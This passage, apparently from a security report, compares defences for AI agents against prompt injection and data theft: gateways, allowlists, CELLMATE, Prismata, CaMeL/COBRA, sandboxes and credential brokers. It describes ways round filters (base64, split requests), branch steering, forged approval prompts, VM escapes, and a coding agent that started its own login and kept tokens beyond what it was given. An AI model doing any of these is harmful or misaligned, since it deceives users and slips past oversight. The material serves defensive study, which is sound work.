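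Data can also leak from an account the assistant is meant to use. In Zenity's demonstration, Claude shared the victim's Google Drive with the attacker. *Egress Control for AI Agents* (2026), a guide for practitioners, lists comments in a company's issue tracker, messages in its chat system and fields in its customer database as further routes. The attacker needs permission to read the data there, which an outside contractor or customer may have.

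Even a message to the user can leak data. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could email its own user without approval, since this seemed safe. Willison reports that a hijacked assistant could put images from an outside server in such an email. When the user opened it, the image request could send the attacker a link for downloading files from the user's OneDrive without signing in.

Inspecting the contents of outgoing requests detects some of these cases. *Egress Control for AI Agents* recommends looking for passwords and keys, for encoded text in a field that should contain a sentence, and for sudden changes in volume, such as a 200-kilobyte request where 200 characters are usual. These checks would probably catch twelve full bills pasted into a quotation form.

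Small amounts of ordinary data are much harder to recognise. An access key has a typical format, but a home address looks the same whether the assistant is sending it to a supplier or a thief. Encoding data in base64 defeated Perplexity's safeguards in CometJacking. A filter can decode base64, but an attacker can invent another code and instruct the model to use it. The Silent Egress experiment suggested that splitting data across requests also works against a filter that examines one request at a time. A filter could look for patterns across requests, but it would then have to distinguish an account number sent one piece at a time from normal browsing.

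To limit the loss of privacy from inspection, the guide advises operators to log each request's size and a hash, which is a short fingerprint computed from the contents. It recommends keeping the full text only when the gateway blocks a request or someone is investigating an incident.

These fixes all work only if traffic passes through the gateway. Many assistants call their tools through MCP servers, separate programs that use a common standard for connecting tools called the Model Context Protocol. These servers make their own connections, so they can still contact any site if the operator restricts only the assistant. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, warns that Cowork's web search and page-reading tools also bypass the network controls.

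### How much an allowlist is worth

*Egress Control for AI Agents* calls refusing all unlisted destinations the most effective single control for an agent, but says an allowlist alone won't stop data theft. Both claims fit the evidence. An allowlist forces a thief, who could otherwise use any web server, to find a permitted service that will pass the data on, and the thief often needs an account there. PromptArmor's attack required an Anthropic account, which Anthropic could trace and close.

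But an attacker needs only one such service, so an allowlist protects data only as well as its most permissive site does. A list of fifty suppliers' tariff pages, all read-only with no customer accounts or reviews, may be safer than a list of three sites that includes Google Docs.

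## Giving wider access: task-specific limits and user approval

A fixed list of sites works badly when finding the right site is part of the task. A user who asks whether the household could pay less for electricity, for example, can't say which supplier has the best offer before the assistant has searched. The same problem arises with a hotel in an unfamiliar town or a spare part that only a few small shops stock. Developers can instead let the assistant visit more sites, limit what it can do, read or send there, and leave the remaining decisions to the user.

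### What a site list costs

Published tests rarely isolate how much a site list, rather than other protections, hinders an assistant. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) gives the closest figures, from tests of a protective system called COBRA. COBRA restricts the assistant to sites that the user's request marks as trusted, plus a list of common infrastructure. It also makes the assistant plan the whole task before looking at the screen. With up to five attempts at each of 361 computer tasks, Claude Sonnet 5 completed 51.0 per cent without COBRA and 38.8 per cent with it.

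The site list probably caused little of that loss. The biggest drop, from 35 to 14 of 47 tasks, was in spreadsheet work, which seldom needs the web. In the Chrome browser, completions fell from 20 to 15 of 46. Most of the tasks involved office programs, image editors and other desktop software, so the result is weak evidence about tasks such as comparing unfamiliar shops.

In some systems the loss is obvious without a benchmark. CELLMATE, a protective layer for browser agents, accepts "purchase a coffee maker on Amazon" but grants no access for "purchase a coffee maker", because the second request doesn't name a site. It would also refuse the electricity question, since "elsewhere" could mean any supplier.

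### CELLMATE: rules for each request

*CELLMATE* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) describes a Chrome extension that controls an agent's individual actions on a site. The extension checks the requests the browser sends, because a website changes the user's data only when it receives one. Rules about clicks would not work, because a click at the same point on the screen may open a message on one page and delete it on another. Blocking navigation also failed in a preliminary experiment, where an agent that couldn't open a site directly searched for it on DuckDuckGo and clicked the result.

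To interpret them, it uses an "agent sitemap", a file in which the site's developer or a trusted third party lists the requests that matter and what each one does. One entry for Amazon, for example, identifies the request that places an order. CELLMATE then proceeds in four steps:

1. **Choose the sites.** A language model predicts which sites the task requires. It sees only the user's request, so text on a web page can't influence it.
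2. **Choose the rules.** For each site, the model selects the smallest set of ready-made rules that permits the task. A rule can allow an action, forbid it, or allow it under a condition, such as a maximum price of $50.
3. **Ask the user.** A dialog describes the selected rules, and the user can change them before approving.
4. **Check every request.** The extension blocks any request that the approved rules don't permit. The rules stay the same until the user changes them.

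Conditions can be harder to write than they look. A limit of $50 per order would let the agent place two orders of $49, so CELLMATE can also count orders. On some sites the total appears on the page but not in the request, so the extension must read it from the page and make sure it's up to date.

Meng and colleagues tested enforcement by assuming that an attacker had already taken over the agent completely. They wrote 12 scripts that attempted attacks on the software-development site GitLab, such as stealing access tokens or deleting projects. The user's task required only reading and writing comments on reported problems, and CELLMATE blocked all 12 attacks. This is good evidence that the enforcement works, because the result didn't depend on a model resisting the attacker. However, CELLMATE doesn't examine the content of permitted actions, so a hijacked agent could still post private data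 in a comment.

Choosing the rules is less reliable. Three leading models chose the correct set in 94 to 100 per cent of tasks, depending on the model and the type of website. In 32 shopping tasks with conditions, they got both the rules and the values right 81 to 97 per cent of the time. One model confused a wish list with a shopping cart because the request mentioned a price limit. The researchers had rewritten the tasks to be clear and realistic, so real requests may be vaguer. They also didn't measure how many tasks an agent could finish under the chosen rules. The extension made a series of page loads 7.25 to 15 per cent slower.

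Zingrillo and colleagues used CELLMATE's sitemaps to measure how much protection rules for actions add to rules for sites. They took 19 attacks from WASP, a benchmark of prompt injections against web agents on copies of GitLab and Reddit. With a site list alone, COBRA blocked the five attacks that contacted another site, but all 14 attacks that misused the permitted site succeeded. With rules for individual actions, it blocked all 19, and the agent still completed every legitimate task. In one case, the user wanted to post a comment, and the injection instructed the agent to add a key that would give the attacker access to the code repository.

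The main obstacle is writing the sitemaps. Meng and colleagues wrote a 51-entry sitemap for GitLab by hand. Zingrillo and colleagues built a crawler that drafts sitemaps automatically, but uncorrected drafts covered every necessary operation in only 18 of 25 web tasks. A small electricity supplier is unlikely to have a sitemap, in which case COBRA falls back on a list of permitted sites. The protection is therefore least precise on the unfamiliar sites for which the user wanted wider access.

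### Prismata: labels for parts of a page

Villa, Tan and colleagues (2026) propose *Prismata*, a defence that needs no help from the site's developer. It protects users of honest sites that display text from strangers, such as reviews and advertisements. Prismata works on the DOM, the browser's tree of page elements, in which each button's path runs from the root of the page through the sections containing it.

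Before the agent sees a page, a language model checks each button, link and form field separately to decide whether the user's task needs it. The model receives only the task and the element's path, so malicious instructions in a review elsewhere on the page can't affect the decision.

Prismata also labels content by its source, which may be the site's developer, its users, marketplace sellers or outside parties such as advertisers. It works down the tree one level at a time and fixes each label before revealing the next level. A heading such as "Customer Reviews" normally comes before the reviews, so Prismata can label the whole section as users' text without reading the reviews. Nothing inside a section can receive more trust than the section itself. The idea comes from the Biba integrity model of 1977, which keeps less trusted data from affecting more trusted data.

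Another model, which is given the task but not the page, decides which sources the task requires. Ordinary code then hides unnecessary content from the agent, makes some of the rest read-only, and rejects any click the labels don't permit. On the comparison site in the tariff task, the assistant might be able to read customers' reviews but not reply to them.

An attacker can still influence the labels if hostile text is on the path to a button and nothing before the text indicates that strangers wrote it. Villa and colleagues looked for such cases on 5,664 real pages, using language models to classify the content. Of 90,408 paths to untrusted content, 1.2 per cent contained something the agent could click or fill in. In 94 cases, about 0.1 per cent of all paths, no heading or other sign before the content indicated that strangers wrote it.

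Prismata was tested on simulated websites with an agent based on GPT-5.4-mini. The attacks were pop-ups that offered a shortcut, claimed the task was finished or told the agent to ignore its instructions.

| Measure | Without Prismata | With Prismata |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded | 85.5% | 0.7% |
| Tasks completed with no attack | 29.9% | 26.6% |
| Tasks completed during an attack | 4.5% | 23.0% |

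An attack counted as successful as soon as the agent clicked or filled in the injected content, even if no further harm followed. When there was no attack, the agent failed about one in nine of the tasks it would have completed without Prismata. In a smaller test with adaptive attacks on 20 tasks, Prismata reduced the attacks' success rates from 65 to 100 per cent down to zero. With so few tasks, the true rate could still be as high as about 14 per cent.

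The extra models also add time and expense. For 20 tasks, the cost rose from $1.11 to $1.62, even with stored labels reused wherever possible. The combined running time of the model requests rose from about 27 to 69 minutes, though Prismata runs many of them in parallel.

Prismata analyses only text, so it doesn't protect against instructions drawn in an image. A fake review can still mislead an agent whose task requires reading reviews. Prismata also wouldn't stop the criminal's comparison site in the tariff example, because the attacker is the site's developer and Prismata would treat the hidden request for twelve bills as the site's own text.

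### Separating the reader from the actor

Another approach keeps untrusted text away from the model that decides what to do. Willison proposed this in 2023, calling it "dual LLM", and in 2025 Debenedetti and colleagues developed it into a system called CaMeL.

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes how a planning model reads only the user's request and writes a program for the whole task. Ordinary software, called an interpreter, runs the program step by step. When a step needs information from an email or a web page, a second, "quarantined" model reads the text and returns a value, such as a price. This second model can't change the plan, and the planner never sees the untrusted text.

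For the tariff task, the plan might be to find the last twelve bills, extract the postcode and consumption, enter them on several comparison sites and report the cheapest offer. A page could still contain a request for the full bills, but no step in the plan would send them.

The separation does not protect the data that passes through the planned steps. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives an example in which the quarantined model drafts a reply to an email and can also see private notes. An injection in the email makes the model quote the notes in the reply, which the plan then sends as intended. The paper also describes a version in which each piece of data carries a tag and a monitor checks the tags before allowing a request.

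Planning everything in advance is fairly easy with tools such as "send email", because their effects are known. On a benchmark with such tools, CaMeL's plans contained about five tool calls on average. On a real screen, the planner has to plan for cookie banners, login pages and failed clicks without seeing any of them. The plans in Foerster and colleagues' system contained about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, and roughly half of a typical plan never ran.

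The researchers retested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 109 tasks it had completed without protection. With the separation in place, it completed 57 per cent of them in at least one of five attempts, but only 28 per cent on the first attempt. The paper's summary uses the higher figure, though the lower one is a better guide for someone who wants a hotel booked once. Villa and colleagues argue that CaMeL's method can't simply be applied to the web, because the meaning of a click depends on the page. The results suggest that it can be applied, but that the assistant then completes far fewer tasks.

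Attackers can also exploit the branches. Suppose the plan includes a step to close a cookie banner if one appears. An advertiser could draw a fake banner inside an ad. The quarantined model would report a cookie banner, and the interpreter would click on it and open the advertiser's site. Foerster and colleagues call this "branch steering". They tried two checks, comparing the screenshot with the page's code and consulting a second model, but some versions of the attack got past both.

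COBRA responds to this problem by having the planner give each branch its own limits on sites, actions and values before the assistant reads any untrusted content. Proxies then check every web request and tool call against the current branch's limits. If the plan needs an important value that neither the user nor an approved source has supplied, COBRA prompts the user for it during planning.

In a 101-task benchmark, branch steering succeeded 94.4 per cent of the time against an ordinary agent and 89.5 per cent against a plain dual-LLM system. It never succeeded against COBRA, which kept 97 per cent of the plain system's success rate on harmless tasks. Zingrillo and colleagues designed both COBRA and the benchmark, and they assumed that attackers knew the design but couldn't adapt to the particular plan.

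Researchers have adopted CaMeL's basic idea in several forms. Microsoft's Fides has the planner produce one step at a time and hides the untrusted text from it. This is more flexible, but in Foerster and colleagues' tests it added 29.6 times the tokens of an unprotected agent, compared with 1.88 times for their CaMeL version. *Twin Agent* (2026) uses a looser division, in which one agent explores untrusted content and passes short hints to another that acts. Developers can limit the length of the hints, which makes the system more secure but less useful. The method has no formal guarantee, since even a short hint might mislead the acting agent.

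Commercial products partly implement this separation. ChatGPT's page-reading model could not access the user's memories, but Tenable could still use its summary to pass instructions to the main model. Anthropic warns of this risk in general. A helper agent can protect the main one by returning structured facts instead of raw text, but the protection fails if developers trust its report more than the page it came from.

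### Reading without sending

An assistant can also read stored copies of web pages, so that its requests never reach the sites. In ChatGPT's optional Lockdown Mode, browsing uses only cached content and no live requests leave OpenAI's network, according to the company's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026). OpenAI introduced the setting for organisations in February 2026 and began extending it to personal accounts in June.

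The restrictions go beyond browsing. OpenAI's help page for the setting, *Lockdown Mode*, lists agent mode, deep research and file downloads among the disabled features. Shopping agents are also unavailable on personal accounts. In the tariff task, ChatGPT could compare published price tables, some of which might be out of date, but couldn't enter a postcode to get a quotation. OpenAI said at launch that most users didn't need the setting.

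Willison (2026) wrote that Lockdown Mode "looks really good to me". It removes many of the ways to send data out, which he considers the easiest part of his "lethal trifecta" to remove. OpenAI doesn't claim complete protection. A cached page or an uploaded file can still contain an injection that distorts the answer, and data may still escape through connected apps. Lockdown Mode doesn't restrict Codex, and users can turn it off for a single chat.

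OpenAI's check on web addresses is less restrictive than a fixed list. ChatGPT can open an address automatically only if a crawler has already found it in public. This suits comparison shopping better, because the crawler may have indexed product pages from thousands of shops that nobody would have thought to approve.

The check is less helpful when a site needs personal details. An address that contains the household's postcode and consumption is unlikely to be in a public index, so a legitimate request for a quotation could trigger the same warning as an attempt to steal data. OpenAI also limits its claim to leaks through the address itself. The page at a publicly known address can still contain false prices or an injected instruction.

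### Why people approve too much

When no rule determines whether an action is allowed, the assistant's program can ask the user. Claude Code originally asked before it changed a file, ran a command or used the network. Users approved roughly 93 per cent of these prompts, according to Anthropic's usage data. The company says people paid less attention to each prompt as they saw more of them, and that this "approval fatigue" appeared within weeks.

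The figure doesn't prove that users were careless, because most of the requests may have been harmless and Anthropic doesn't say how many harmful ones users approved. But someone who has found nearly every request acceptable has little reason to read the next one closely.

Anthropic reduced the number of permission prompts by 84 per cent by running Claude Code's commands in a sandbox. Inside it, Claude Code can change files in its working folder but has no network access by default, so most steps no longer need permission. Claude Code also has an automatic mode in which software approves the safer actions. This software misses about 17 per cent of cases in which the model goes beyond what the user wanted.

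Experienced users of Claude Code approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often. Supervising an agent this way requires knowing enough to notice when something is going wrong. Anthropic doesn't expect this of office workers using Claude Cowork, who may not recognize a shell command that deletes files. It recommends fixed limits wherever the typical user lacks the expertise to judge an exception.

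Lasting permissions also reduce the number of prompts, but they can cover more than the user intends. Matt Robb chose "allow always" while thinking about the wording of one message, and he expected Muse to ask again before sending it to anyone. The permission covered every future recipient, so Muse sent his home address to everyone who made an offer on his Facebook listings.

NVIDIA's security team rejects such permissions for actions that break the sandbox's limits, writing that "Allow-once / run-many is not an adequate control." It says the user should approve each instance separately. This rule would probably have protected Robb, who would have been asked about each buyer. But asking about every small step would bring back the frequent prompts that made Claude Code's users inattentive. NVIDIA therefore recommends permitting routine work in advance and prompting the user only in infrequent,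 unforeseen cases.

A narrower permission could be a reasonable compromise. Muse might have asked Robb whether it could give his address to one named buyer, for that sale only. Jason Aten believed he had refused to share his text messages with Muse, but it received them anyway. According to Engadget, he argued that even if he had clicked something without realising it, a system shouldn't surprise people like this.

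### Keeping the prompt outside the model

If a hijacked model writes the approval prompt, it can describe a harmful action as a harmless one. In the tariff task, the prompt might read "Shall I get your exact quotation?" while the model prepares to send twelve bills. If the model also relays the user's answer to the rest of the system, it can report an approval that the user never gave. Zenity used a similar trick against Atlas by writing in its injected text that the user had already agreed.

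A program outside the model should therefore create the approval prompt from the actual request, hold the request until the user answers, and receive that answer directly. The prompt can then show where the data will go, what it contains and how much a purchase will cost, regardless of the model's description of the action. Persuading the model never got past Atlas's built-in block on the final purchase button, although Zenity found another way around it.

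CELLMATE follows this principle when it asks the user to approve a set of rules. The dialog contains descriptions from the trusted rule library and values that a model derived from the user's request, but no text from the pages the agent will visit. Safe Url, OpenAI's check for leaks to third parties, runs when the assistant is about to send information. If it asks the user for confirmation, it shows them that information.

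The timing of approval also matters. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, researchers reported three flaws in Claude Code that let code run before the user had agreed to anything. In the most direct case, a project folder contained a settings file with an attacker's command. Claude Code read the file and ran the command at start-up, before asking whether the user trusted the folder. Anthropic fixed the flaws by delaying these steps until the user had answered.

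### Which actions justify an interruption

In its advice for coding agents, NVIDIA divides actions into those the agent may take freely, those that need approval each time, and those the agent may not take even with approval. The last group includes changes to the agent's own configuration, which only the user can make, by hand.

In its advice to administrators of Lockdown Mode, OpenAI also considers who could see the result. Reading from a trusted app carries less risk than writing to it, and writing is most dangerous when an outsider might see the text, as in a public comment or a shared document. Money and reversibility also matter, since a user can close an unwanted page but may not be able to cancel an energy contract without a fee.

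Applied to the tariff task, these principles could lead to the following rules.

| Action | Treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Open a public tariff page | No prompt | The address contains no private data |
| Find the current supplier's bills | No prompt | The user asked for this |
| Enter the postcode and consumption on a new site | Ask once for each site | A new recipient gets private data |
| Send full bills to a comparison site | Refuse | The comparison doesn't require them |
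| Send a message to a supplier | Ask each time, showing the text and recipient | The user can't recall it |
| Sign a contract | Ask each time, showing the supplier and price | It commits the user's money |
| Change mailbox sharing or the approval rules | Refuse, and leave it to the user | It could expose data or disable later checks |

With ten comparison sites, these rules produce about ten prompts, which may already be enough to make the user stop reading them. A separate checking program, such as Muse's Sentinel, could approve the routine cases, but the user would then not see its mistakes.

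Users also can't tell from a prompt whether an unfamiliar company is honest. If the criminal's comparison site looked professional, most people would probably agree to send it a postcode and a consumption figure. The criminal would receive those two facts but not the bills, because the gateway would block them even if the user wasn't paying attention.

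## Running the assistant on an isolated cloud machine

A gateway can block a transfer only if the assistant can't switch the gateway off or send traffic around it. That depends on the machine the assistant runs on. Muse, Gemini Tasks and Dots all run on cloud machines, and the companies behind them rely heavily on separating those machines from each other and dividing each one internally.

### What the move to the cloud protects

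A hijacked assistant on a cloud machine can't search the user's laptop for passwords or contact the cameras on the home network unless the user has connected those devices to the cloud machine. Its browser also has its own cookies, so it isn't signed in to the bank just because the user is.

The cloud adds a risk that a laptop doesn't have, because many customers' assistants run on the same hardware, close to the company's own systems. Anthropic says that when Claude runs code in its chat app, isolation protects the company's infrastructure and separates customers from one another, since no code runs on the user's computer. Muse's machines connect to Meta's critical infrastructure but should have no access to it, according to UNN's *Vulnerability was discovered in Meta's Muse AI agent before launch*, which relays reporting by 404 Media.

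The accounts the user connects remain exposed, and the cloud machine also accumulates private data. In *How We Built Safety Into Muse*, Sheasha (2026) calls each user's machine "the system of record" for everything that person puts into Muse. He is a vice president at Meta, so this is the company's own claim about its design.

Users can also connect the cloud machine to their own devices. James (2026), in *I asked Meta's Muse for its filesystem*, found guides in Muse's files for working with a paired Mac, home devices and Tailscale, a service that joins a person's devices into one private network. OpenAI lets users attach their own computers to a Dot. Each connection gives a hijacked assistant a possible route to those devices.

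### What an attacker has to break

An attacker who hijacks the model can make it run commands inside its sandbox. To escape, those commands must break the isolation between the sandbox and the host machine. Programs use system calls to get files, memory and network connections from the kernel, and the main types of isolation differ in which software handles these calls. Virtual machines also need a hypervisor, the software that runs them and simulates their hardware.

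The table draws on Anthropic's guide for companies that host agents. gVisor is a program that developers can put between a container and the kernel.

| Type | What answers system calls | What an attacker must break to get out | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Container | The kernel of the machine underneath | That kernel, unless a careless setting already leaves a way out | Low |
| gVisor | A separate program that imitates a kernel | gVisor first, then the real kernel through the limited access gVisor has to it | Almost none for calculation, but up to 200 times slower for heavy file use |
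| MicroVM | The VM's own kernel | The hypervisor, its few simulated devices, or the kernel code that serves them | Starts in under 125 milliseconds with Firecracker |
| Full VM | The VM's own kernel | The same, usually with more simulated devices to attack | More memory and a slower start |

A container's strength depends on how the operator sets it up. Anthropic recommends removing special privileges, running the agent as an ordinary user, making the container's own files read-only and limiting which system calls the agent can make. If the operator shares a folder of access keys with the container, an attacker can read the keys without escaping the container.

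An attacker who exploits a flaw in a VM's kernel gains control of that VM only. A microVM leaves out most simulated devices, which leaves an attacker less code to probe. Firecracker, Amazon's open-source software for running microVMs, uses less than 5 megabytes of extra memory for each one, so a company can run a separate machine for every user or task.

Anthropic rates both gVisor and VMs as excellent if set up correctly, but warns that a VM isn't automatically the safer choice. SC Media's *Linux bug dormant for 16 years can cause a VM escape* describes an example from 2026, a memory error called Januscape in KVM, the part of Linux that runs VMs. Most machines never use the affected code, but those running one VM inside another do.

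iTnews' *Researchers turn PwnEscape Linux flaw into Firecracker breakout* reports that the other flaw, PwnEscape, was in the underlying machine's kernel, in the network code that handles packets from the VM, rather than in KVM or Firecracker. The researcher Paulos Yibelo used it to take over that machine from inside a microVM. He ran Firecracker without the extra confinement that operators are supposed to add, and Amazon said its own services were unaffected. An attacker could therefore use a VM's network connection to attack the underlying machine as well as to send data out.

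### How Meta divides Muse's machine

Meta gives each user a VM and runs the assistant in a restricted container inside it. Sheasha says Meta designed the system assuming that the agent may be under attack. He describes the result as two separate security areas on one machine.

The container holds the program that runs the model's working loop, the model's tools and the user's working files. Linux normally gives its administrator account, root, control over the whole machine. In Muse's container, root corresponds to an account without special rights outside the container, so an attacker who takes over the container doesn't gain control of the VM. Programs in the container also can't inspect programs outside it or change the VM's network settings, which they might otherwise use to route traffic around the gateway.

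Outside the container, Meta runs three services that a hijacked agent must not control. The first uses models and classifiers to check the main model's inputs and outputs for prompt injections and other dangers. The second stores the user's credentials. The third is Sentinel, Muse's outbound gateway.

| Part of the system | What it contains | What an attacker who controls it could get |
|---|---|---|
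| The container | The agent, its tools, working files and memory | Those files, and any request that Sentinel allows |
| The rest of the user's VM | Sentinel, the safety checks and the credential store | The real credentials and a way out past Sentinel |
| Meta's server underneath | The VMs of several users | Other users' data and perhaps Meta's own systems |

Each row requires a more serious breach than the row above. Researchers at the security company NebuSec got from the first row to the second, according to TechRadar's *Meta Muse can be hacked to access user private chats*, but did not demonstrate an attack on the third. Meta has fixed those flaws. Koebler (2026), in *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse ‘VM Escape' Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch*, reports that shortly before the product's release, Meta also fixed a flaw that allowed an escape from the VM.

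James's findings support parts of Meta's description. He asked Muse to archive the files it could access and send them to his Google Drive, and it sent about 6.8 gigabytes, including the scripts that start the container. He also found that Muse processes video files in an additional sandbox with no network access, which limits the damage if a malicious video exploits a fault in the program that opens it.

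James received the files because he had connected his Google Drive and asked for the transfer, not because he had escaped from the container. The export is therefore weak evidence about what a stranger could take, but it shows that gigabytes of data can leave the machine through a connected account while the container and the VM remain intact.

### Following one request to a mail provider

Suppose the user asks Muse to email BrightVolt, their current electricity supplier, and find out whether it charges a fee for leaving early. The user connected the mailbox some weeks ago by signing in on the mail provider's own page. The provider then issued a token, a long secret string that a program sends with each request in place of a password.

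Muse's agent doesn't have that token. The newsletter *Zuckerberg's Persistent Assistant* describes a background program that holds the real passwords and tokens, while the agent works with surrogates. A surrogate is a stand-in value that is useless to anyone who takes it elsewhere. Together with Meta's own statements, this suggests the following route for the email:

1. **The agent writes the request.** Inside the container, it gives its mail tool the recipient and the text. The request carries the surrogate, which the mail provider would reject.

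2. **Sentinel checks the request.** It can allow the request, block it or pass it to the user, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). If the user has let Muse read mail but not send it, Sentinel should block the request here. SiliconANGLE reports that Sentinel asks the user if no existing policy covers the request. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), Muse also checks with the user before it sends an email.

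3. **The real token replaces the surrogate.** This happens at the boundary with the internet, where the agent can't see it. The safest order is to make the swap only after approval, so that a refused request never carries the real token.

4. **The provider sends the email.** It receives an ordinary request with a valid token, and the agent gets back a confirmation.

When Muse fetches a bill, its request takes the same route, but the user may not see a prompt because they have already allowed Muse to read mail. The attack in the tariff task exploits this permission. Asking the user to approve every message would bring back approval fatigue, a risk Meta executives acknowledged to Axios.

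Muse allows narrower permissions than "read" and "send". Axios reports that users can limit a permission to a particular task, service, transaction or period. In the tariff task, the user could let Muse read the mailbox for only an hour. If the attacker's message arrived the next day, Muse would need a new permission to fetch the bills.

Meta says Muse can pay through Link, a service from the payment company Stripe that creates a one-time card for a purchase and hides the user's real card details. A shop that kept the number couldn't charge it again. But if a hijacked Muse persuaded the user to approve the wrong purchase, they could still lose what it cost.

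### Keeping a credential from the agent

A credential broker is a service that holds the real credentials and adds them to approved requests. The simplest alternative is to give the sandbox its own token, in a file or an environment variable (a named setting that programs can read). Cloudflare considers this the least secure method because the operator has to trust that nobody will compromise the sandbox and that it won't accidentally leak the token. An attacker who gets the token can use it from their own computer, where the sandbox and its gateway have no effect.

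Developers can build a broker by writing a tool for each service or by using a proxy that adds credentials to the agent's own web requests. For example, when the agent calls a mail tool to fetch a message, a program outside the sandbox makes the request to the mail provider. A single proxy can work with many services, but it has to decrypt HTTPS traffic, which carries the risks described earlier.

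OpenClaw's documentation describes placeholders for the keys that users need to access an AI company's models. OpenClaw calls these placeholders "sentinels", but they are unrelated to Meta's gateway. The real key replaces the placeholder as a request leaves, so the key doesn't appear in logs or error messages. This protects the user's account with the AI company, which an attacker could otherwise use at the user's expense, but it doesn't protect a mailbox password in the same way.

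A broker also has to check where each request is going. Otherwise, a hijacked assistant could send the surrogate to `collect.example`, and the broker would add the real token for the attacker to read. Deno, which offers microVMs for running untrusted code, lets developers combine a broker with an allowlist so that an unexpected host never receives a credential, but without the allowlist, the code can contact any host. A flaw in Docker's sandboxes could send keys to unapproved destinations until it was patched on 30 November 2026, according to PCQuest's *AI API keys at risk*.

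An agent may also obtain a credential that the broker never gave it. Microsoft describes an early test in which a coding agent's short-lived GitHub token expired. The agent read its own source code, worked out how to start a new login, and asked a researcher to complete it. It then saved the new tokens in its own files. No attacker was involved, and the agent was only trying to finish its work. Microsoft concluded that it had to enforce limits on credentials outside the agent.

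For a personal assistant, that means hiding the stored password and also preventing the agent from starting its own login and collecting the result. Otherwise, a hijacked agent could show the user a genuine sign-in page at a plausible moment and obtain a token that the broker doesn't control.

### Why access remains dangerous without the password

A broker has no information about why the model made a request. A search for last month's bill and a search for every message containing "password" can both be valid requests to the same mailbox, and the broker adds the real token to both unless a policy distinguishes them. The attacker can therefore read whatever the token gives access to without learning the token itself.

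The broker still reduces the damage, because an attacker can misuse it only while controlling the assistant, whereas a stolen password may work from anywhere until the owner changes it. The operator can also log every request and cut off access in one place. Anthropic gives the VM in Claude Cowork a token with limited rights for each session, and can revoke it without revoking the user's own token.

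A mailbox is a difficult case because shops and banks email password-reset links and login codes, which can give access to other accounts. In an attack on Claude in Chrome, Zenity's researchers took over the victim's Slack and X accounts by resetting the passwords. A broker for the mailbox wouldn't have prevented this, because the assistant only needed to read the reset messages.

Meta therefore filters one-time passcodes out of the email that Muse reads. A researcher got past the filter with specially formatted text, according to eWEEK's *Meta Muse $300,000 Bug Bounty Security Flaw Explained*. For stronger protection, a user could connect only a separate mailbox that receives electricity bills but no codes from banks or shops. The assistant could not then read the user's other email, including any contract the user forgot to forward.

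### What each layer of Google's design can block

Google illustrates the design of its Gemini agent with a task similar to the tariff comparison. The user's electricity bill was $389 last month, and Gemini has to use the supplier's website and old statements in the mailbox to find out why. The table summarises Google's own description of the protections.

| Layer | What it sees | What it can do |
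|---|---|---|
| Agent Compute Engine | The machine on which browsing and code run | Confine both to a microVM |
| Injection classifiers | Search results, web pages, emails and files before the planning model reads them | Detect hidden instructions |
| Outbound link rules | Web addresses and other outside destinations | Stop Gemini from opening them or passing data to them |
| Policy Guardian | Shell commands, scripts and file changes before they run | Permit them, suggest a safer way, ask the user or block them |
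| Action Safety Agent | The user's request, the steps so far and the exact action proposed | Block abusive automation or ask the user to confirm |
| User takeover | Sign-in and sign-up pages | Hand the live browser to the user |

The link rules and the microVM are fixed limits outside the model. Google says it uses the link rules because no detector catches every injection. The rules work with Safe Browsing, Google's list of dangerous sites, and are meant to stop links that carry private data. They resemble ChatGPT's address checks, described earlier, and probably share some of their gaps.

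Policy Guardian checks the commands Gemini runs inside the microVM. In Google's example, Gemini writes a script that compares hourly electricity use with hourly prices and finds that a heat pump starts at about 4 p.m., when electricity is expensive. Fixed rules let routine commands through quickly. If a command is ambiguous or risky, a language model compares it with the user's request and the session history. This can catch attacks as well as mistakes by Gemini, such as deleting too many files after an earlier step failed.

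The Action Safety Agent covers what Gemini does on websites and in connected apps. Google says the agent checks actions that would change something, even if the user has chosen "Always allow" for that site. This addresses the kind of mistake Matt Robb made with Muse. The check depends on a model's judgement, so it can miss a harmful action or interrupt a harmless one.

At the supplier's sign-in page, Gemini stops and gives the user control of the cloud browser. The user types the password and hands the browser back. In the United States, Google's password manager can also fill in a saved login on approved sites, and Google says the password never reaches its models. A hijacked page therefore can't make the model reveal it. But once the browser is signed in, Gemini can use the supplier account without knowing the password. Users can clear these saved logins, which is worth doing after a task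 they don't expect to repeat.

Google says its security staff tested the layers together before launch by hiding injections in documents, emails and web pages. Its description explains what each layer should do but includes no success rates, so readers can't judge how often one layer catches an attack that another has missed.

### Anthropic's choices for different users

Anthropic uses a different type of isolation for each of its main products. Claude's chat app runs code in a gVisor container on the company's servers and deletes the files after the session. Little can go wrong outside the container, but the assistant has no lasting workspace. Claude Code runs on the programmer's own computer, where the operating system enforces the sandbox described earlier.

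Anthropic originally chose a full VM on the user's computer for Claude Cowork, whose users are mostly office workers. The VM could access the folder the user selected and a settings folder, while the user's main credentials stayed in the computer's password store. Users could make a folder read-only, or let Claude change files but not delete them.

Anthropic later moved the model's working loop out of the VM, because any fault during VM startup had made Cowork unusable. Code that Claude wrote still ran inside the VM, which limited its access to files and the network, so Anthropic says the change had little effect on security. Anthropic also moved locally installed MCP servers out of the VM and onto the user's computer. Those servers have whatever access the computer gives them, so a user who installs a carelessly written one loses part of the VM's protection.

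The VM also hid Cowork from companies' security software, which could detect that a VM was running but not what happened inside it. Administrators can retrieve logs afterwards, but Anthropic acknowledges that this doesn't replace live monitoring. Any employer whose staff use an assistant on someone else's cloud machine faces the same trade-off.

Cowork now runs in the cloud by default. The Hacker News' *Claude Cowork Flaw Could Let AI Agent Escape Its VM* (2026) reports that this avoids a flaw that could let the agent in the local version escape to the user's Mac. OpenAI's Dots also run in the cloud and have stricter limits during background research, as described earlier.

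Anthropic concluded from its own failures that software many companies use and test is more reliable than components it builds itself. Its hypervisors and gVisor have been dependable, but a proxy it wrote let data out of Cowork. By that reasoning, Muse's Sentinel and Google's Action Safety Agent deserve closer scrutiny than the VMs around them, since they are newer and fewer outsiders have examined them.

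### The tariff attack, layer by layer

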